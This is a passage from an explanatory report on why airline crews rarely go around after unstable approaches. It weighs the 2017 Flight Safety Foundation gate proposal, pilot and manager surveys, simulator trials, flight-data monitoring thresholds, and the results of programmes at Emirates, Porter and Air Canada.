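The criteria probably require go-arounds from many low-risk approaches, particularly at 1,000 feet, where the crew still has time to slow down and finish setting the flaps. But strictness can't be the main reason for low compliance, because crews also land from more than 80 percent of the worst unstable approaches. Simulator studies suggest that airlines could lower the height for a compulsory go-around to 300 feet without making landings worse. Those studies did not test whether crews would then start slowing down later, which is the main worry about lowering the height.

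### One limit for every runway

Under most airlines' rules, a jet slightly over the speed limit must go around whether the runway is long and dry or short and icy. Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots see the difference and lose respect for a rule that ignores it. Airlines seem to accept this in practice, since many don't flag an approach with only one exceedance in their flight data. Go-arounds also carry risks, and full compliance with today's criteria would mean about fourteen times as many.

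Blajev and Curtis also see a conflict within the criteria from 2000. On a circling approach, the aircraft may still be turning towards the runway until 300 feet, but on a straight approach in clear weather it must be stable by 500 feet. A pilot could easily conclude that 300 feet is safe for both. The comparison is imperfect, because a circling crew has planned the turn, while a crew that is high and fast has to lose energy it didn't plan to have.

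Crews go around after less than a fifth of dangerous breaches, so they are not ignoring only the harmless ones. Looser criteria would make many mild cases compliant, but most of the dangerous landings would still happen.

### Where pilots would draw the line

A second experiment in the 2012 survey examined the personal limits of 1,754 of the pilots. Smith and colleagues asked each pilot to imagine an approach in clear weather, with randomly assigned wind, runway length and braking conditions. The pilots then said how large a deviation at various heights would make them go around, by their own standards rather than their company's.

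The pilots generally wanted to be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but thought they could correct speed and descent rate until about 500. At 1,000 feet, more than 80 percent would continue the approach at 10 knots above the reference speed. More than half would do so at 500 feet, and nearly one in five at 50 feet. Pilots were stricter about the flight path. Between 30 and 40 percent would accept more than one dot of deviation at 1,000 feet, but only 10 percent would at 500. Poor braking made a particularly large difference to their answers.

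These results show less disagreement with the Foundation's criteria than they seem to. In clear weather, the criteria of 2000 don't require an aircraft to be stable until 500 feet, and they allow 20 knots above the reference speed. A pilot who would continue at 1,000 feet while 12 knots too fast therefore meets the criteria, though perhaps not a stricter airline's rules. The answers about flight path at 500 feet are a fairer test. On those, about 90 percent of pilots were at least as strict as the published limit.

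Blajev and Curtis also report a separate survey, with 2,035 responses from pilots at six North American airlines: two international jet carriers, three regional jet carriers and a turboprop carrier. Pilots gave the lowest altitude from which they believed "a safe go-around could be executed" in various conditions. If the aircraft was not fully configured, 81 percent chose 500 feet or higher. If it was 20 to 25 knots too fast, only 43 percent did, and 28 percent chose the runway threshold or later.

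The question could mean either the lowest height from which the aircraft can climb away safely or the latest point at which the crew should decide. Many pilots probably took it the second way, because an aircraft without its landing flaps has less drag and should climb away more easily. The answers are consistent with pilots wanting the flaps and gear set early and tolerating excess speed for longer, but they don't show where an airline should put a gate.

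William Curtis told the aviation magazine Premium on Safety (2020) that pilots who landed and pilots who went around both found their airline's criteria unrealistic for that day's flight. Pilots in the main survey seemed less critical. All four groups averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 6 when rating their agreement with their company's policies on unstable approaches and go-arounds.

### The gates proposed in 2017

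Blajev and Curtis proposed new guidelines that separate two questions: whether the approach is stable, and whether the crew must go around.

| Height above the ground | Target | If the aircraft misses the target | Call by the pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet (800 to 1,500, depending on the aircraft) | Landing gear and flaps set for landing | Continue only if it can be fully stable by 500 feet | "Configured" or "not configured" |
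| 500 feet | Fully stable | Continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet | "Stabilized" or "not stabilized" |
| 300 feet and below | Fully stable | Go around without hesitation | "Stabilized" or "go around" |

Slides from 2017 on the website of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, label the first two gates "should be" and the third "must be". The gates are the same in cloud and in clear air. The monitoring pilot makes a call at every gate, even when all is well, so that silence is a warning. If something is wrong, the pilot repeats the call, for example every 50 feet, until the crew corrects the fault or goes around.

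The proposal is stricter than the 2000 criteria on speed, in that it cuts the tolerance from 20 knots to 10. A jet that stays 15 knots above its reference speed throughout the approach would no longer meet the speed criterion.

The case for letting crews continue past 1,000 feet depends on how fast a jet can slow down. With its gear and landing flaps out on a three-degree path, a jet typically loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile. It descends about 300 feet per nautical mile, so it covers about 1.67 nautical miles between 1,000 and 500 feet. At 15 knots per mile, it loses 25 knots over that distance, so a jet with a final approach speed of 140 knots can pass 1,000 feet at up to 165 knots and still be stable at 500. If it loses only 10 knots per mile, the maximum speed at 1,000 feet drops to about 157 knots.

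The jet in the earlier example passed 1,000 feet at 170 knots with its last stage of flap not yet set. Under the 2017 proposal, the crew could continue if they expected to be at 145 knots or less (10 above the reference speed) by 500 feet, which is just possible if the jet slows by 15 knots per mile. But that rate applies only with the landing flaps already out. At 10 knots per mile, the jet would still be doing about 147 knots at 300 feet, and the crew would have to go around.

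Blajev and Curtis chose 300 feet by calculating how much height an aircraft loses before it starts to climb. Their extreme case is a jet at its reference speed with its engines idling, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate. Certification rules allow eight seconds for the engines to reach the thrust needed to climb. If the descent doesn't slow during those eight seconds, the jet loses 200 feet and has 100 left. Two other methods in their report give losses of about 100 and 64 feet.

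That margin assumes an immediate decision. At 1,500 feet per minute, four seconds of hesitation would use up the remaining 100 feet. Some real approaches have also descended faster than the "extreme" case. The same method gives a loss of 293 feet for the Burbank jet, which came down at about 2,200 feet per minute, and 440 feet for the Mangalore jet, which was descending at 3,300 feet per minute at 500 feet. The real losses would have been smaller, because both jets were far above their reference speeds and a pilot can trade extra speed for height. Neither crew could have been stable by 500 feet, so the proposal would have required both to go around well before the last gate.

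### Guided discretion

Blajev and Curtis would also let crews adjust some limits in advance. In their example, an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. In the briefing before descent, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway with a slight headwind, but would keep the limit at seven on a short, contaminated runway with a tailwind. The airline would set the conditions for any change, such as the agreement of every crew member and a fixed percentage of spare runway.

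Floating for three more seconds uses about 750 feet of runway, by the FAA rule of thumb that Blajev and Curtis quote, so the crew can check beforehand whether there is room. Leaving this decision to the crew seems fairly safe because they make it half an hour before landing, when nobody is yet trying to rescue an approach. Judging at 1,000 feet whether the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet is riskier because the crew does it during the descent, when they are busiest.

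### The simulator experiments

NASA and the FAA tested whether a 300-foot gate would work. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft* (Campbell, Zaal and colleagues) combined three experiments with 60 pilots. They flew simulators of a Boeing 737, a Boeing 747 and an Airbus A330, in crews of a captain and a first officer from the same airline.

In the first two experiments, the crews had to land every time. They took over at 500 or 300 feet, or also at 100 feet in the first experiment. The aircraft was often too fast, descending too quickly or off the correct path when they did. The runway was wet, the air was turbulent, the aircraft was at its maximum landing weight and the autopilot was off. A good landing meant touching down 1,000 to 2,000 feet past the start of the runway, with the main wheels on either side of the centreline, while descending at no more than 6 feet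 per second.

In more than 4,000 landings, crews did about as well from 300 feet as from 500. Deviations at those heights moved the touchdown point by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways. Deviations at 100 feet moved it by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways. Campbell and colleagues concluded that 100 feet was too low for a final gate and 300 feet was acceptable.

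However, the experimenter told the crews about the deviations before each run, so they didn't have to notice them. The flaps and gear were already set. Crews who took over at 300 feet were at most one dot off the path, while some who took over at 500 were 1.5 dots off. The results therefore support continuing from a modest, known deviation, but are much less informative about a crew that arrives at 300 feet badly placed or unaware of the problem.

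The paper also treats wind oddly. In the second experiment, wind affected touchdown more than anything else the researchers varied, yet the paper plays this down in its conclusions and recommends the same criteria in all weather. That recommendation may still be right, since the effect of wind was similar from every height and the target speed already includes a correction for it.

*Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, describes the third experiment, in which 24 of the pilots could go around. All 768 approaches were stable at 1,000 feet, but on most of them the simulator pushed the aircraft off its speed or path between 500 and 300 feet. The crews had a card with the proposed limits and instructions to go around at 300 feet if the aircraft was outside those limits, or earlier if either pilot was uncomfortable.

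The crews went around 416 times, just over half the time before reaching 300 feet. But of the roughly 193 approaches that were outside the limits at 300 feet, 84 ended in a landing. The crews therefore complied about 56 percent of the time, in a simulator with no passengers or schedule, under simple rules they had just learned.

Most crews who landed from approaches that were outside the limits at 300 feet seem not to have noticed the breach. Asked whether the aircraft had met the criteria, pilots wrongly said it had in 73 of 90 answers. Many of the breaches were tiny. In the 737, the usual fault was excess speed, mostly by only 1 or 2 knots. These landings were about as good as those from stable approaches, with a median touchdown rate of 4.4 feet per second compared with 4.2. The comparison favours the crews who continued, because many of the worse approaches had already ended in go-arounds.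 Still, it supports the claim that a hard limit rules out some approaches that pose no extra danger. Campbell and colleagues suggest allowing momentary deviations that the crew corrects by 300 feet.

The final recommendation keeps checks at 1,000 and 500 feet and requires a go-around at 300 feet unless the aircraft meets all of these criteria:

- speed between the target and 10 knots above it
- less than one dot off the glideslope and the localizer, where available
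- no alert from the terrain warning system
- engines running above idle, so that thrust is available quickly

The terrain alert replaces a fixed limit on descent rate because descent rate at 300 feet had little effect on the landings, and because the alert triggers at lower descent rates as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. Campbell and colleagues added the engine requirement because many pilots asked for it.

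Pilots did not clearly prefer the looser rule. Of the 24 who tried it, 10 found its criteria unacceptable and 12 would have changed its 300-foot height, mostly to 500 feet. They split 11 to 11 on whether its criteria were better than their own airline's. Before the first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots had said they were satisfied with their airline's existing criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the view that pilots generally ignore the rule because they find it unrealistic.

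### Has any airline tried it?

The review committee for the 2017 project recommended an operational trial before Flight Safety Foundation formally adopted the new gates. It is unclear whether a trial took place, and the Foundation does not seem to have published results. Campbell and colleagues mention that several airlines had revised their criteria, but don't name them or say whether they chose 300 feet.

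The clearest signs of uptake are in business aviation. Charlie Precourt, a former space shuttle pilot who chairs the safety committee of the Citation Jet Pilots Association, promoted the proposal at a 2021 convention, according to Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*. In *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3*, the series' writer, also a pilot, adapts the proposal by lowering the last gate from 300 feet to 200 but adding a go-around at 1,000 feet if the aircraft is not configured.

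The 2017 gates do not seem to have become standard among British operators. In its August 2026 notice, the Civil Aviation Authority mentions only single gates and the usual split by weather, not a compulsory gate at 300 feet.

### The case against a lower gate

At 300 feet, the example jet is about 24 seconds from touchdown, compared with 41 seconds at 500 feet. A crew that decides to go around at 300 feet has less time to prepare for a manoeuvre it rarely flies, and the project's own review had already linked late decisions to high-risk go-arounds.

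Under the 2017 proposal, the decision to continue past the earlier gates would also depend on a forecast by people who are already trying to land, whereas a fixed rule at 1,000 feet requires no forecast. A crew as trusting as the first officer at Burbank could pass 1,000 feet believing it would be stable by 500, then pass 500 believing it would be stable by 300.

Pilots' objections to the criteria may partly be excuses. Blajev and Curtis concede that pilots who landed from an unstable approach may call the criteria unrealistic to justify what they did, and then carry that belief into the next approach. Smith and colleagues also leave open how far the personal limits reflect the normalization of deviance. In the main survey, pilots who had only gone around agreed with company policy somewhat more than pilots who had only landed (4.78 against 4.37 out of 6), but the survey can't show whether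 disagreement leads pilots to land or landing leads them to disagree. If Curtis is right that pilots who went around also found the criteria unrealistic, excuses can't fully explain the objections, because some of those pilots had no unstable landing to justify.

The Civil Aviation Authority warns that a lower gate in good weather may lead to more rushed approaches. If crews treat the gate as a deadline, lowering it lets them slow the aircraft later. Blajev and Curtis agree with the Authority that weather doesn't justify separate gates, but they conclude that the compulsory gate should be lower in all conditions.

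The simulator experiments can't settle this dispute, because the researchers set the aircraft's speed and position at the start of every run, which gave crews no chance to delay slowing down. Smith and colleagues also warned that lowering the height without improving crews' awareness might increase risk. There is therefore a fairly good case for tolerating a brief, shrinking deviation at 1,000 feet. The case for making 300 feet the first compulsory gate is weaker because it relies on those simulator landings.

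### What evidence would decide it

Airlines could answer part of the question from recordings they already have. They could sort approaches by whether the aircraft was stable at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet, then compare the rates of hard landings, deep landings and tail strikes. If aircraft that were unstable at 1,000 feet but stable at 500 landed as safely as those that were stable throughout, the 1,000-foot gate would mostly be flagging low-risk approaches. The British ratio of 80 to 100 can't show this because it combines mild and severe cases. In 2017, Flight Safety Foundation planned future work to find the point at which an unstable approach becomes riskier than a go-around.

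To test the Civil Aviation Authority's warning, a trial would need some fleets or airlines to change their gates before others. It would mainly measure the share of approaches still unstable at 500 feet. An airline with 500 landings a day has roughly 7,300 unstable approaches a year at the usual rate. If the new gates raised that by a tenth, the extra 730 would be about six times the change that chance alone would typically produce, so one year would be enough to detect it. Accidents are too rare to use as the measure, but the lesser mishaps might be common enough.

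The compliance rate would be a poor measure of success. Once a rule stops requiring go-arounds from aircraft that recover by 300 feet, compliance rises even if every crew flies exactly as before. A trial would show real improvement only if it found fewer bad landings, or more go-arounds from approaches still unstable at 300 feet, without more problems during go-arounds.

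## What do airline managers know and do about it?

Most managers in the main survey did not know how often their own crews went around from unstable approaches, and few felt much urgency about it. Many airlines also set their monitoring to ignore the mildest breaches, and crews that land from an unstable approach often hear nothing afterwards. The survey is small, though, and some managers who reported high compliance may have been right or may have meant a different measure.

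### 128 managers

The Presage Group, which surveyed pilots for Flight Safety Foundation, also surveyed managers online. Blajev and Curtis report that 880 people visited the site but only 164 (19 percent) finished the survey, compared with 34 percent for the longer pilots' survey. Only 103 had the authority to change their airline's go-around policy or recommend changes, as Presage required. Presage added 25 people who handled daily quality control, after checking that their answers did not differ systematically from the others', and analysed all 128. By job title, about three in ten were captains, instructors or check airmen (pilots who test other pilots), and only 2 percent were directors or above.

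Blajev and Curtis question whether the sample is valid and reliable, since most people who saw the survey chose not to complete it. They suspect that the managers who completed it cared more about the subject than those who didn't, in which case the results would overstate how much managers know. They also see the low response as a sign of disengagement. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of a 2014 summit, the researchers attributed managers' reluctance to discomfort about the gap between policy and practice. Some visitors may also have opened the survey and found it wasn't meant for them.

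Presage asked managers for three compliance rates. The counts below come from rounded percentages, so one column is one short.

| | Whole industry | Own company | Own company, according to its flight data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who gave a figure | 34 | 54 | 54 |
| Average figure | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| Gave a figure below 10% | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 10% to just under 50% | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| 50% or more | 5 | 19 | 24 |

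The two groups of 54 are not the same people. On each question, more than half of the managers gave no figure, although 91 percent said their company had a flight data programme.

Managers were better informed about the industry than their average estimate suggests. Of the 34 who estimated the industry's rate, 20 put it below 10 percent, fairly close to the true figure of about 3 percent. A minority guessed much higher, up to 80 percent, which pulled the average up to 20 percent. More surprisingly, only 14 of the 128 managers said that their own company's flight data showed a rate below 10 percent.

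### Could the high figures be right?

Blajev and Curtis think most of the high company figures are wrong, but they had no way to verify them. They note that if the figures are accurate, the survey happened to reach unusually compliant airlines. A few managers may well work for such airlines, since the Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied widely between US carriers. But if the average go-around rate is 3 percent, airlines with a rate of 50 percent or more can account for at most 6 percent of all unstable approaches. In the survey, 24 of the 54 managers who reported a rate from flight data said it was 50 percent or more. That seems too many, unless the airlines were small or several of the managers shared an employer.

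Some airlines' software may count only severe cases, which would raise their compliance rates. Some managers may also have taken "compliance" to mean the share of all approaches on which the crew followed the policy, whether by being stable or by going around. If 4 percent of approaches are unstable and crews land from 97 percent of those, such a manager would correctly report about 96 percent compliance, even though crews almost never go around when they should. The published results don't show how many managers read the question this way. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that managers lack a common measure of compliance than that they are badly wrong about their own airlines.

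### The managers who saw a serious risk

On average, managers slightly disagreed that they felt any urgency to act on their company's go-around rates (3.1 on a scale from 1 to 6). Presage then used a statistical method to group managers with similar answers, and found 45 who saw a high risk and 83 who saw a lower risk.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree) | Saw high risk | Saw less risk |
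|---|---|---|
| Feels an urgency to act on go-around rates | 4.20 | 2.41 |
| Has superiors' support in managing those rates | 4.56 | 5.35 |
| Is comfortable raising the issue with senior management | 4.57 | 5.39 |
| Thinks the company's go-around procedures are unrealistic | 3.16 | 1.72 |
| Debriefs every crew that breaks the policy | 3.16 | 4.19 |

These gaps are partly a result of the method, which used the same answers to form the groups. The answers it did not use are more informative. Managers who saw a high risk more often said they had known the industry's rate and their own company's before the survey. They were also more than four times as likely to say their flight data showed compliance below 10 percent. But they more often had the power only to recommend changes, not to make them.

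Blajev and Curtis regard the worried managers as the realistic ones, which is plausible. However, if compliance really was higher at some airlines, managers there had less reason to worry. Most of the worried managers agreed that their superiors supported them, though they agreed less strongly than the other managers did. The difference in power may be the more serious problem. Perhaps the people who handle flight recordings every day see how rarely crews go around, while those who set policy see only a summary.

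The same report also criticizes industry discussions of go-around compliance because they tend to drift towards preventing unstable approaches. Prevention can't help with the landing excursions that follow a stable approach, which are about half of the total. Managers still have a good reason to prefer it, because it also avoids the risks of a go-around. But an airline that counts only its unstable approaches doesn't learn how often its crews go around after one.

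### Breaches that raise no alert

One exceedance is usually enough to require a go-around, but many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it has two or more, and some issue only a low-level alert for fewer than three.

Suppose the example jet passes the gate five knots too fast, with everything else in order, and lands. A programme that looks for two exceedances will not report the approach. If the last stage of flap has not been extended either, the programme will report it, but perhaps only as a minor event.

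The US data-sharing programme counts only approaches with three or more exceedances. It also applies looser limits to egregious approaches, according to slides on ICAO's website. The speed limit rises from 20 to 35 knots above the reference speed, the descent limit from 1,000 to 1,500 feet per minute, and the tolerance on the glideslope and localizer from one dot to two. The example jet could descend at 165 knots and 1,400 feet per minute without exceeding the looser speed and descent limits.

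Airlines have considerable freedom to choose such thresholds. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, lists example events for operators to develop with their own limits.

Airlines have practical reasons to choose loose settings. Strict settings produce false alerts, as Data4Safety found with descent rates, and someone has to check each alert. According to *The Automatic Identification of Unstable Approaches from Flight Data*, airlines invite pilots to discuss selected flights that were "genuinely unstable", and selecting them takes a data analyst and a check pilot a good deal of effort. At the usual rates, an airline with 500 landings a day has about 19 that follow unstable approaches, and spending half an hour on each would take nearly ten hours.

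Separate gates for cloud and clear air make automated tracking harder, because the software has to determine which gate applied. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team has matched flight recordings with archived weather data, so *Stabilised Approach*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, overstates the difficulty when it calls automated tracking "impossible" under such a policy. A single airline, though, may not have the means to do this.

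Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about a small breach if their managers don't want to hear about it. Pilots may not know the alert settings, but they notice that nobody calls them about small breaches.

An airline could avoid much of this by having its software record every exceedance and whether the crew went around, while analysts looked closely at only the worst approaches. This would give the airline a true compliance rate. The US programme was moving in this direction in 2022, with new measures that would show the height at which an aircraft met each criterion for being unstable.

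### After the landing

Presage also asked managers whether they debriefed every crew that broke the go-around policy, and 37 percent did not agree that they did. Blajev and Curtis point out that the statement began "I debrief" rather than "our company debriefs", so a colleague may have spoken to the crew instead. But managers who debrief every crew they hear about will still miss the breaches that raise no alert.

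Some airlines do talk to their crews about unstable approaches. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, writes that operators' safety departments analyse these events with flight data and discuss them with the pilots. Crews corrected a third of the unstable approaches reported in 2024 rather late. But the figures cover only reported approaches, which are the ones most likely to lead to a conversation.

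Going around and continuing therefore have very different consequences. A no-fault policy protects a crew that goes around, but the manoeuvre still attracts attention. The controller has to make room, the passengers want an explanation, and some airlines require a report. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team lists slow reporting systems and the belief that a go-around report could harm the crew among the factors that may influence pilots, but it did not measure how much they matter.

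A crew that lands from a mildly unstable approach may leave no sign of it except on the flight recorder, and nobody asks about it if the software that checks the recordings doesn't flag it. But a crew that follows the rule and goes around may have to explain why. William Curtis told Premium on Safety in 2020 that managers showed "an unintended acceptance" of the state of compliance. He said pilots made their own decisions "because they knew there was little oversight from management".

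Official guidance still pays more attention to crews that go around than to crews that continue and land. *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), an August column in AIN by a business aviation writer, criticized the new British safety notice for not discussing crews that continue. This is slightly unfair, because the Civil Aviation Authority does tell airlines to find out why their crews continue by combining flight data, safety reports, training records, cockpit observations and crew comments, and then to change training and procedures accordingly. But the notice tells airlines to assure pilots of support for going around, and does not say how to respond to an individual crew that lands without good reason.

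### Would following up bring back fear?

Asking about every such landing could make pilots feel accused. They might then file fewer safety reports, and the airline would lose information that it can't get from recordings. A recording can show that the jet was 20 knots too fast, but not that a late runway change distracted the crew, or that the first officer wanted to go around and kept quiet. Pilots have some reason to be wary. The airline in the Mangalore accident, for example, had counselled pilots over hard landings.

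Blajev and Curtis say the follow-up should be non-punitive. They also recommend that, where necessary, airlines and pilots' associations agree on how to use flight data to manage go-around compliance. A promise from managers not to punish pilots might not be enough on its own, because the same managers decide on promotions and discipline.

Such agreements already govern much routine monitoring. European regulatory guidance asks for a written procedure, signed by the airline's management and pilots' representatives, that sets out who may see the data, when a pilot loses confidentiality, and when the airline may offer a briefing or extra training. In the United States, many airlines have a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, who can match a recording to the names of the crew. Some managers may have told Presage that they don't debrief every crew because they aren't allowed to know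 who the pilots were.

If the example jet passes the gate too fast and without its last stage of flap, then lands, an analyst might first confirm that the data are sound. The gatekeeper would then call both pilots, ask what happened and whether either had considered a go-around, and pass the answers to the safety department without names. If ten crews say that controllers at one airport keep them too high, the airline can raise this with the controllers. The pilots also learn from the call that someone noticed their unstable approach, when they would otherwise have heard nothing.

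Confidentiality can go too far if it prevents anyone from asking the crew about the flight. *Breaking the silos*, guidance from the European flight data monitoring forum EOFDM, has a chapter on the potential conflict between keeping the data confidential and using it more widely for safety.

The hardest question for an agreement is how to treat a crew that knew it was breaking the rule. Protection usually excludes wilful misconduct. The FAA, for example, may not use data from an approved monitoring programme to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A captain who knows the approach is unstable and lands anyway has arguably acted deliberately. Treating every such landing as wilful would leave few of the pilots the airline most needs to hear from protected, but the airline also needs a way to deal with a captain who ignores the rule every week. One solution is to protect ordinary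 cases and agree beforehand on how many repeats would lead to compulsory training or a loss of confidentiality.

An airline can also check whether follow-up discourages reporting. Flight recorders capture unstable approaches whether or not pilots report them, so the airline can compare the ratio of reports to recorded breaches before and after it starts calling crews. If the ratio falls, the pilots probably don't believe the no-fault promise. According to ICAO slides, at least one airline has tried close oversight, setting compliance targets and investigating all its unstable approaches from June 2013 to May 2015.

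## What has raised compliance?

Two Canadian airlines have reported large improvements after rewriting their go-around rules and the related cockpit calls. Porter Airlines' go-around rate more than doubled, and Air Canada's landings from unstable approaches fell by about two thirds. But neither airline seems to have published its compliance rate before and after the change, and both changed several things at once. Simulator trials with control groups could show which changes matter, though their organizers have released almost no figures.

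### Targets and investigations at Emirates

The airline that investigated all its continued unstable approaches from June 2013 to May 2015 was apparently Emirates. Blajev and Curtis don't name it in their slides, but a chart for the same dates in Smith's *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project* (2018) is headed "EK Go Around Rate", and EK is Emirates' airline code. (Martin Smith heads Presage, the consultancy behind the pilot survey.) The airline also set targets for compliance and worked to make staff aware of how rarely crews complied.

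William Curtis argued for targets at a 2014 summit, Flight Safety Foundation reported. He said that managers who have a target will set up processes to reach it, and that "without those targets, you're going to manage something else that day."

The chart shows Emirates' go-around rate, which is a poor measure of compliance. In the United States, a little under a quarter of go-arounds follow an unstable approach. At an airline with the same proportion, doubling compliance would raise the go-around rate by less than a quarter, and a season of bad weather could hide that increase or cause a similar one.

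The few airlines that reported near-perfect compliance off the record offer no lessons, because they gave no public account of what they did.

### Porter Airlines

Porter began its programme in 2015 with Presage's help. Gronlund, the airline's director of flight operations, describes it in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*. Under the old procedure, the monitoring pilot checked the approach silently at 500 feet and spoke only to call "go around" if it was unstable. Now the pilot must say "stable" or name the deviation, at 500 feet and again at 100. Porter also addressed crews' incentives through its go-around reporting and no-fault policy, and tracked the results in flight data.

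Go-arounds for all reasons rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Gronlund also said in a testimonial that Porter managed to "double the number of go-arounds from unstable approaches" while reducing unnecessary ones. The testimonial appears in Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Workshop*, a brochure that advertises both a 2018 course and Presage's services. The brochure gives no counts and does not define "unnecessary", but the claim fits the rise in the total.

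A doubled rate can still be very low. If 4 percent of Porter's approaches were unstable, 1.73 go-arounds for every 40 unstable approaches, or 1,000 flights, would mean a compliance rate of about 4 percent at most. Gronlund's remarks about unnecessary go-arounds suggest that the new procedure may require fewer go-arounds, in which case compliance with it could be higher.

More of the go-arounds now happen at or below 100 feet. Gronlund takes this as a sign that the procedure works, because crews have time to correct an approach before giving it up. But late go-arounds tend to be riskier, so Porter may have replaced some easy early go-arounds with more difficult late ones.

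A small airline's go-around rate can also jump for reasons unrelated to its procedures. Smith quotes a flight data manager who noticed five go-arounds just before touchdown at Toronto's island airport on 11 November 2016 and pointed to that day's weather reports. Porter's old rate was five go-arounds in about 6,700 flights.

### Air Canada's lower limit

According to Air Canada's slides, *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, the airline developed its programme from 2018 to 2020 as a test of the Foundation's 2017 proposals and introduced it as the pandemic took hold. Crews still aim to have the flaps and gear set by 1,000 feet and to be fully stable by 500, but the limit for an unstable approach is now 200 feet, 100 feet lower than the Foundation proposed. Air Canada also wrote new calls for the approach and landing.

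| Measure | Rate in 2019 | Later rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach continued to landing | 1.10 | 0.36 | −67% |
| More than one dot above the glideslope, 1,000 to 200 feet | 1.65 | 0.37 | −78% |
| Long flare (floating before touchdown) | 3.25 | 1.03 | −68% |
| High speed at landing | 1.58 | 0.31 | −80% |

The slides claim a 74 percent reduction in continued unstable approaches, but their own rates give 67 percent.

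Compliance may have risen far less than this. Suppose that crews used to land from 970 of every 1,000 unstable approaches. A fall of 67 percent would leave about 320 such landings. Crews could have reached that number by going around from 680 of the 1,000, which would be an extraordinary change, or by flying only about 330 unstable approaches and still landing from 97 percent of them. The drop in glideslope deviations suggests that better flying explains much of the result.

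The looser limit may also explain some of the drop. If Air Canada now counts only approaches that are still unstable at 200 feet, the rate would have fallen even if crews had changed nothing. The other three measures don't depend on the go-around rule, so they are better evidence of a real improvement, provided that the airline kept measuring them in the same way. The pandemic makes all four harder to interpret. Lighter traffic meant fewer awkward speed instructions from controllers, but pilots were also out of practice, and the rate of unstable approaches across the industry rose sharply in spring 2020.

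Air Canada's 99 percent reduction in "go-around exposure" on landing comes entirely from moving the touchdown limit. From 2021 to 2023, 153 of its aircraft touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only two landed beyond the new limit, which depends on landing performance and can be as far as 4,000 feet along. AIN (2017) quotes Curtis on another operator, probably Porter, that had cut its go-around exposure by 90 percent. If he meant the same thing by the term, that figure also shows how many fewer go-arounds the rule required and doesn't measure whether crews obeyed it.

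### Several changes at once

At all three airlines, managers changed several things at once and had no comparison group. Porter's crews got new calls, new check heights and a new approach to reporting, while managers watched the flight data more closely. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether compliance rose because of the calls or because pilots realized that someone was watching.

Go-around rates can also change without any programme. In the United States, the share of egregious unstable approaches that ended in a go-around rose from 16 to 18 percent before the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's remedy was due. The team asked airlines to review their go-around procedures and training by the end of 2024 and revise them by mid-2025. It budgeted only about 12 working days per airline for the review and 30 for the revision.

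Successful programmes are also more likely to be published. Smith said in 2018 that Presage had studied more than ten airlines and was assessing another 11, but very few have published results. An airline has little reason to present a failed programme at a conference, and a consultancy has even less reason to publicise one.

Porter's package probably raised its go-around rate, since the 130 percent rise is much larger than the drift in the US figures. But there is no good way to tell how much each part contributed. It is fairly likely that approaches and landings improved at Air Canada, but unclear whether crews became more willing to go around.

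### Trials with a control group

Presage tested its procedures in airline simulators with 30 volunteer crews, who flew 300 test approaches. Some were stable and others had minor or major faults. Smith describes four groups:

| Group | Crews | Preparation for the ten test approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Existing procedures (control) | 6 | Study guide |
| Active calls at 1,000 and 500 feet | 9 | Study guide, videos, 45-minute interactive briefing, tutorial on the touchdown zone, six practice approaches |
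| Passive calls at 1,000 and 500 feet | 9 | Same as above |
| Active calls, taught by e-learning | 6 | Study guide, videos, 30-minute briefing without interaction, tutorial on the touchdown zone |

Pilots make an active call on every approach and a passive call only if something is wrong. The two groups of nine had the same preparation, so a difference between them would show the effect of the active calls. A difference from the control group would be harder to interpret because the control crews had no practice approaches. The crews and the simulator staff didn't know which faults to expect, though the crews knew what training they had received. One aim was to confirm that compliance improved, but Smith's slides give no compliance rates.

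Presage ran a similar comparison for owners of Cessna Citation business jets, who often fly alone. ACSF's *Owning the Go-Around Button*, an article by a journalist who took part, says one group flew as usual while another learned to question the approach aloud at 1,000, 500 and 200 feet. The trained pilots flew more precisely and were better at recognizing when to go around, but the article does not say how much better.

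The owners' association has since promoted the method, and FlightGlobal reports that its members have had no runway excursions since the programme began. However, they were already unusually safe. ACSF says that they had no accidents from October 2020 to mid-January 2022, while other Citations had 51 accidents or incidents. At the others' rate, the members' roughly 1,000 aircraft would have had about seven accidents or incidents. Volunteers met to turn the recommendations into cockpit practice only in late summer 2021, so the new calls can't explain most of that record. Pilots who join a safety-minded association are probably more careful to begin with.

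A trial with 20 Gulfstream crews followed. According to FlightSafety International, the training company that hosted it, half the crews would get the new procedures and half would be a control group. FlightGlobal later said publication was imminent, but FlightSafety does not seem to have released a comparison of the two groups.

### Why active calls might work

When pilots speak up only if something is wrong, silence may mean that the approach is fine, or that the monitoring pilot is busy, looking elsewhere or reluctant to speak. Blajev and Curtis found that in most crews who continued an unstable approach, nobody had decided to continue. A compulsory call at least makes someone assess the approach and state the result aloud.

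They recommend several other features:

- The pilot who reports the aircraft's condition should not be the one who decides whether to go around, so that both share in the decision.
- The call should state a fact, such as "not stabilized", because a junior pilot can say this more easily than tell a captain what to do.
- The other pilot should answer "roger" or "continue". Answering "landing" makes it harder to change course a few seconds later.
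- If the fault persists, the caller should repeat the call and finally say "go around".

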